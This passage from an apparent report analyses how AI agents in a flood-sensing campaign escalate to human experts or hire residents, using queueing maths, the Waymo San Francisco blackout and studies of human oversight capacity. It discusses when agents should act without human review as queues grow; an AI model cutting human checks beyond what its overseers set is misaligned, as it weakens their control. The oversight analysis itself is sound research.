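In the earlier cost example, a resident charged 15 for the trip and misread one gauge in ten, which brought the average total cost to 55. A trained team cost 100. The resident would also usually arrive first. If the team needs an hour to reach the bridge and the city needs the 3 p.m. level by 3:30, only the resident can report it in time.

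Those figures assume that the assistant's instructions are correct. If the assistant explains the scale wrongly and the resident misreads the gauge half the time, the average cost rises to $15 + 0.5 \times 400 = 215$, more than twice the cost of the team. It is therefore better to wait for specialists when nobody knows how to interpret the gauge, unless the reading would come too late to use.

The figures also leave out the risk of an accident. Suppose a serious accident costs 1,000,000. The resident's advantage of 45 then disappears if the resident's chance of having one is 1 in 22,000 higher than the team's. No campaign could show that an untrained person on a flooded riverbank is that safe. The window photo suggested earlier might be safe enough. The campaign could ask for it immediately and send the team later to take a second reading as a check.

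A city's flood team normally has insurance through its employer. A resident who answers a request on a phone may have none that covers paid work, so the campaign should arrange cover before it sends anyone. It is less clear who is responsible for a wrong reading. Machlev and Sarne raise the question for search and rescue but don't answer it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper about agents that hire people, suggests that agency law might treat both an AI agent and its user as "agents" delegating tasks down a chain of command, but it deals with crimes, not honest mistakes. It seems fairest to hold the city responsible for a wrong water level, because it chose to rely on a stranger's photo and the stranger only followed instructions. Keeping the assistant's messages with the photo would at least show whether the resident misread the gauge or the assistant sent them to the wrong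 one.

### Out of practice

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while removing the routine work that would keep them skilled. Crowdsensing has the same problem. If drones read every clear gauge, the hydrologist sees only images in which smears or branches obscure the gauge, and begins each call without knowing how the river has changed that day.

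Residents would have even less practice. Zhu and colleagues expect amateurs to become proficient quickly with an AI's help, but under the shares they assume, only 50 of 1,000 readings reach emergency mode. If those 50 readings come from different bridges, nearly every visit will be made by someone doing the task for the first time.

The rural ultrasound study offers mixed evidence on how much repetition helps. The odds of a complete exam were 2.9 times as high after an operator's first ten scans as during them. But an exploratory analysis that allowed for differences between operators found no clear benefit from experience, so the better operators may simply have done more scans. Neither analysis measured how fast skill fades between rare calls. Wright and colleagues note that communities lose expertise when trained staff move elsewhere, and suggest concentrating the work in a few "super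 users" at each site.

A campaign could do something similar with five regular residents, who would each make ten trips instead of one. The random checks proposed earlier would also give the hydrologist practice. Checking one photo in 20 would mean reading 50 mostly ordinary photos out of every 1,000, enough to stay familiar with how each gauge normally looks.

### Who pays for the waiting?

Regular helpers spend time waiting even if nobody calls. Suppose a resident stays on call for eight hours beside a gauge that needs one reading an hour. At a 5% emergency rate, the resident can expect to make 0.4 trips and earn 6 at the earlier price of 15 per trip, or 0.75 an hour. If the campaign paid 10 an hour for standby, each trip would cost 200 in waiting time alone, twice as much as sending the flood team. If one resident covered five gauges, the waiting cost would fall to 40 per trip. Using amateurs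 is cheap mainly if the campaign doesn't pay them to wait, or if many gauges share the same few people.

Online marketplaces avoid standby pay by advertising a job only when it comes up. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can use an ordinary programming interface or the Model Context Protocol to search for workers by skill, location and price and hire them directly. The site holds the payment until the worker completes the task. An AI manager could use it to look for someone near the bridge.

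It is unclear whether a worker would come when the agent fails. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* counted 303 active listings on 20 February. In October, Pérez Colomé (2026) described the site's success as symbolic for now in *Hire a human*. None of these numbers measures how often workers finish a job correctly or how soon they arrive.

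YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, so most of this market is still people hiring people. About 49% of the listings required action in the physical world, 37% asked for a photo as proof, 31% for proof of identity and 11% for proof of location. The advertised price doesn't cover the exposure these requirements create, or the unpaid time workers spend finding, vetting and waiting for tasks.

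YeckehZaare also scored each listing from 0 to 5 by how much proof it demanded. By those rules, a harmless job like going to a bridge and sending a photo with its location would score 5. Sensing work needs this kind of evidence, since a photo without a location could show any river. But a campaign can limit the burden by asking only for the photo's location, deleting it after the check, and not requiring identity documents for a job worth 15.

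Listings with an agent or bot label required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks more often than those with a human label (75% against 55%). The labelled listings came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data, so it may not hold up. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers do a lot of unpaid "invisible labor". They blame the lack of a place where workers and requesters can talk as equals, and suggest such a place could help workers form unions. Their emergency mode doesn't provide one, because the resident at the bridge talks only to an AI assistant.

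## What happens when many agents need help at once?

Agents can fail together, although most of the calculations so far have treated each failure as independent. The spray that blurs one drone's photo will probably blur photos at other bridges on the same river, and the agents handling those photos will all need a hydrologist within the same hour. A power cut, a network fault or an error in a shared model can also stop many agents at once.

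Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several US cities, had a shared fault during a series of storms in May 2026. The company had updated all 3,791 cars to stop them from driving into floodwater, but the update didn't work, and on 21 May it suspended service in five cities, as The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* reports. A flood campaign would have a further problem, because the storm that disables its agents is also the reason the city needs their data.

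### Thirty experts and a storm

Suppose a campaign runs 2,000 microtasks an hour and calls a human for 15% of them, the upper limit that Zhu and colleagues guessed for parallel mode. If each of the 300 requests takes five minutes, they keep 25 experts busy. The campaign employs 30, who can handle 360 requests an hour.

Call centres estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang. Let $\lambda$ requests arrive per hour, let each of $n$ experts handle $\mu$ per hour, and let $a = \lambda/\mu$ be the number of experts the requests keep busy. The chance that a request has to wait is

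$$C = \frac{\dfrac{a^n}{n!}\,\dfrac{n}{n-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\frac{a^n}{n!}\,\frac{n}{n-a}},$$

and the average wait, counting requests that get an answer at once as zero, is $W = C/(n\mu-\lambda)$. In the example, $n = 30$, $\mu = 12$ and $a = 25$. That gives a 25% chance of waiting and an average wait of 15 seconds, so five spare experts are plenty. The margin is thin, though.

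| Share of microtasks escalated | Requests per hour | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 300 | 25% | 15 seconds |
| 17% | 340 | 68% | 2 minutes |
| 17.5% | 350 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 18% or more | 360 or more | – | No stable average |

The formula fails once requests arrive as fast as the experts can answer them, because $n - a$ is then zero or negative. The queue keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts, so there is no stable average to calculate. The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently. If a gust of wind produces 50 requests in one minute, people will wait longer than the times in the table, even if the hourly total stays below 360.

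If a storm raises the escalated share to 60%, the campaign gets 1,200 requests an hour but can still answer only 360, so the queue grows by 840 an hour. After 30 minutes, 420 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait about 70 minutes. If the storm ends then and requests fall back to 300 an hour, the experts shorten the queue by only 60 requests an hour and need seven hours to clear it.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses the same type of queue for escalations and adds a stricter test. Even when the queue is stable, calling a human is useless if the average wait is longer than the time available to reverse the action. If the city needs a reading within half an hour, a 70-minute wait is too long for a human to help.

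### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests spiked and created a backlog.

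According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose far above normal and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them at intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

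Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic or other drivers rather than dark signals.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A few of the stops hindered emergency crews. A disabled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for more crews.

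The city's dispatchers also had to wait for help. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Reports of stranded cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so stopping new trips did not quickly clear the streets.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had delayed both its remote assistance and its hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. City officials said retrieving cars was not the city's job, and Waymo agreed it had relied too much on first responders. The two sides still disagree about how much, as city records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two.

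Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as cars began having problems. That seems right about the timing, but the software also contributed. It kept cars stopped until someone answered, so they blocked streets when answers were slow.

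Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to request fewer confirmations. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo has trained its hotline dispatchers further and set up a triage system for urgent problems, and that it told the hearing it now keeps a line open to the city during large events. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Koopman also recommended mock disaster drills with city officials.

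### How many people were answering?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Waymo hasn't published the equivalent figure for the night of the blackout, and at the hearing it declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

The ratio means little without knowing how often cars request help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for that rate in February 2026, and all seven refused to give it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency varies. In its letter to the senator, Waymo wrote that an answer takes seconds on average, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a person replies.

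These figures are puzzling. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people could give 8,400 an hour, more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed all day. Perhaps far fewer people were on duty in December, or few of them were certified for this kind of request, or confirming a crossing in gridlocked traffic took minutes. The staff were also serving other cities. But the number of people may not have been the main problem.

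In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests another explanation, which he calls speculation. Driverless-car companies often sort and assign requests poorly when there are too many, and this can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helping the car at the back of such a line achieves nothing until the car at the front has moved.

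A robotaxi fleet resembles the proposed campaign in the ways that matter most for queues. Many machines run the same software across one city, a shared pool of people advises them, and a single event can make them all ask for help at once. The blackout is therefore good evidence that a fallback that works on ordinary days can fail in a disaster. It is weaker evidence about how long a hydrologist's queue would get, because reading a smeared gauge takes much longer than approving a crossing.

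Crowdsensing campaigns differ from Waymo in two other important ways. A drone that has landed on a riverbank doesn't block an ambulance, so a campaign can usually let its agents wait. But Waymo could end the surge by suspending its service, since people can find another way home, while a campaign that shuts down in a flood has failed at its main purpose.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

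A person's limited attention can cause delays even without a disaster. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, had people search for victims with teams of 4, 8 or 12 robots. Some participants only steered the robots to new areas, some only looked for victims in what the robots saw, and some did both. Those who did both couldn't manage 12 robots and found only half as many victims as those who only looked.

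Participants explored about equally well whether or not they also had to look for victims, which suggests that steering limited the size of the team. Wang and colleagues concluded that designers should automate navigation and let people recognize the targets. The crowdsensing design already automates navigation, since AI workers direct the robots. The hydrologist should therefore be able to cover more than 12 drones, as long as the drones can fly themselves. They may not be able to in high wind, and a pilot who takes over one drone can't help the others.

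People who supervise LLM agents seem to manage only a few when they follow the work closely. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three. The developers missed errors and requests for clarification more consistently than other signals, and they sometimes returned to an agent to find it had been waiting for an answer.

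Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run together, summarizes each agent's work and highlights any agent that needs attention. Sixteen developers completed short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, the peak number of agents they ran at once rose from an average of 2.31 to 3.25, and they completed 63% more tasks per minute, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A dashboard like this would help a hydrologist see which drone is waiting, but probably wouldn't make it easier to work out what is wrong with the photo.

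Experts in the crowdsensing design only answer requests, so each could cover far more agents. If each agent does one microtask an hour and escalates 15% of them, an expert who spends five minutes on each request can serve at most 80 agents. If agents escalate 60%, the same expert can serve only 20. A staffing ratio based on an ordinary day is therefore a poor guide to how many experts are needed during a storm.

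### Answering the right requests first

A first-come, first-served queue would waste most of the experts' time in the storm example. Suppose each reading is useless after half an hour. Once the storm is 13 minutes old, every new request will get its answer too late, and the experts will soon be spending all their time on readings that nobody can use. The system should at least drop a request when its deadline passes.

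It should also put the most valuable requests first. A reading from a bridge that the city may have to close matters more than one from an empty field, and a drone low on battery above a crowd matters more than either. By analogy with Smith's point about blocked cars, a failed network relay shared by ten drones should come before the individual drones.

But sorting doesn't add capacity. In the example, 840 of every 1,200 requests still go unanswered, and sorting only changes which ones.

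### One answer for many agents

Waymo's blackout region is a more powerful remedy because it removes requests from the queue. One person marks the area, and hundreds of cars no longer need to send the same request. In a flood, a hydrologist who finds that spray is spoiling the photos could likewise send "stay back and zoom" to every drone with the same symptoms.

A shared fix must resolve more than 93% of the extra requests to stop the queue from growing, though. The storm adds 900 requests an hour to the usual 300, and the experts have room for only 60 more. If the fix resolves 80% of the extra requests, the experts still get 480 requests an hour, down from 1,200 but above the 360 they can handle.

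As with a stored fix, a wrong answer would spread to every agent that used it, and here it could spoil hundreds of readings an hour. The campaign should try the fix on a few gauges first and have someone check the results. That might take ten minutes, but the alternative is a 70-minute queue. Waymo's failed flood update shows that a fix sent to a whole fleet may not solve the problem.

Experts could also get through requests faster if the AI supervisor drafted answers for them to approve. To keep up with 1,200 requests an hour, 30 experts must average less than a minute and a half on each. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of office workflows, shows that the relevant measure is total human time per task, including time spent reviewing drafts and redoing work after a bad one slips through. If reviewing a draft takes one minute, and one draft in ten leads to another five minutes of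 work, the average is exactly a minute and a half, so the queue never settles.

### Asking less when the queue is long

Under the basic rule for calling a human, a longer queue makes a call less worthwhile, so agents should act alone more readily as the queue grows. Saketos and colleagues prove a version of this for simulated experts. For each level of confidence, the best policy is to call a human only while the queue is below a certain length.

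Suppose an expert's time costs 10 per request, an error costs 400 and each minute of waiting costs 2. With 30 experts working, each request already in the queue adds ten seconds to the wait.

| Requests already waiting | Wait | Cost of a call | Escalation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 minutes | 10 | 0.975 |
| 90 | 15 minutes | 40 | 0.90 |
| 420 | 70 minutes | 150 | 0.625 |

With 420 requests waiting, a worker with a 70% chance of being right should submit its reading instead of joining the queue. The real thresholds should be somewhat lower, because this calculation ignores how much each request delays the ones behind it.

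Errors also do more harm in a flood. If the cost of an error doubles to 800, the threshold at 420 waiting requests rises from 0.625 to about 0.81. A rule based only on the queue would therefore make agents guess too readily during a flood. Readings that skip the queue should at least be labeled as unchecked, so that the city doesn't close or open a road based on one.

An agent can also look for the missing information itself before it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one human. When an agent has done all the work it can alone, two limits on the number of failed searches determine whether it should search again or ask. A successful search avoids interrupting the human and leaves more of their attention for the other agents. As a working example of a movable threshold, the paper mentions OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, whose customer-service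 agents have rules for calling a human that can change when staff are short.

Asking for help less often may also reduce approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that a system that escalates everything can be less safe than one that escalates less, because reviewers get tired. Some queue models leave this effect out. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), for example, assumes that people answer perfectly however long the backlog gets, and leaves fatigue to future research. The figures in the table rest on the same assumption, so they overstate the benefit of calling a person.

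### Extra people on call

Keeping up with 1,200 requests an hour would take 100 experts, 70 more than the campaign employs. If the extra 70 join half an hour into the storm, they stop the queue from growing but don't shorten it. Another 20 experts would clear the 420 waiting requests in an hour and three quarters.

At the earlier standby rate of 10 an hour, keeping 70 people on call would cost 700 an hour, or about 6.1 million a year. If the campaign used weather forecasts to limit paid standby to 240 hours of expected storms, the cost would fall to 168,000. Forecasts wouldn't help predict a blackout or a faulty model update, so the campaign would have only its usual 30 experts to handle those.

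Waymo says it has more than 100 specialists available around the clock for its most serious incidents. They support its incident managers and don't appear to answer routine requests from cars, so Waymo's use of them doesn't show how well a paid crowd would help answer queued requests.

The location of the extra people also matters. On the night of the San Francisco blackout, 911 operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. If a campaign relied on the local flood team for emergency mode, that team would probably be busy. People who read photos remotely can live anywhere, preferably outside the storm's path so that they still have power. Residents who photograph gauges have to be nearby, so emergency mode is the harder of the two fallbacks to expand.

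### Waiting safely

Some agents will have to wait even if the campaign manages its queue well, so each needs something safe to do in the meantime. *SARC* requires a system to refuse an action if no human can review it in time. This works well for a doubtful water-level reading, which the AI manager can hold back, but badly for a car at a dark intersection, which blocks the road if it doesn't get permission to go.

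Smith has argued for years that standards should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Aurora says that if nobody answers one of its trucks, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey's office points out that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without human help. If a drone is to land while it waits for help, the campaign has to choose a landing place that the river won't flood.

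Waymo appears to have become quicker to withdraw its cars. When heavy rain flooded San Francisco on 18 November 2026, Waymo had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast, and it paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

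A sensing campaign could shrink in the same way. Cutting the work from 2,000 microtasks an hour to 600 would reduce help requests to 360 an hour, the most that 30 experts can answer. But agents still complete 40% of microtasks alone in the storm, so the 1,400 cancelled ones would include about 560 readings that agents would have completed without help. It makes sense to ground drones that could hurt someone if they got stuck. The others should keep flying, and when one fails at an unimportant gauge, the campaign can record the reading as missing without calling anyone.
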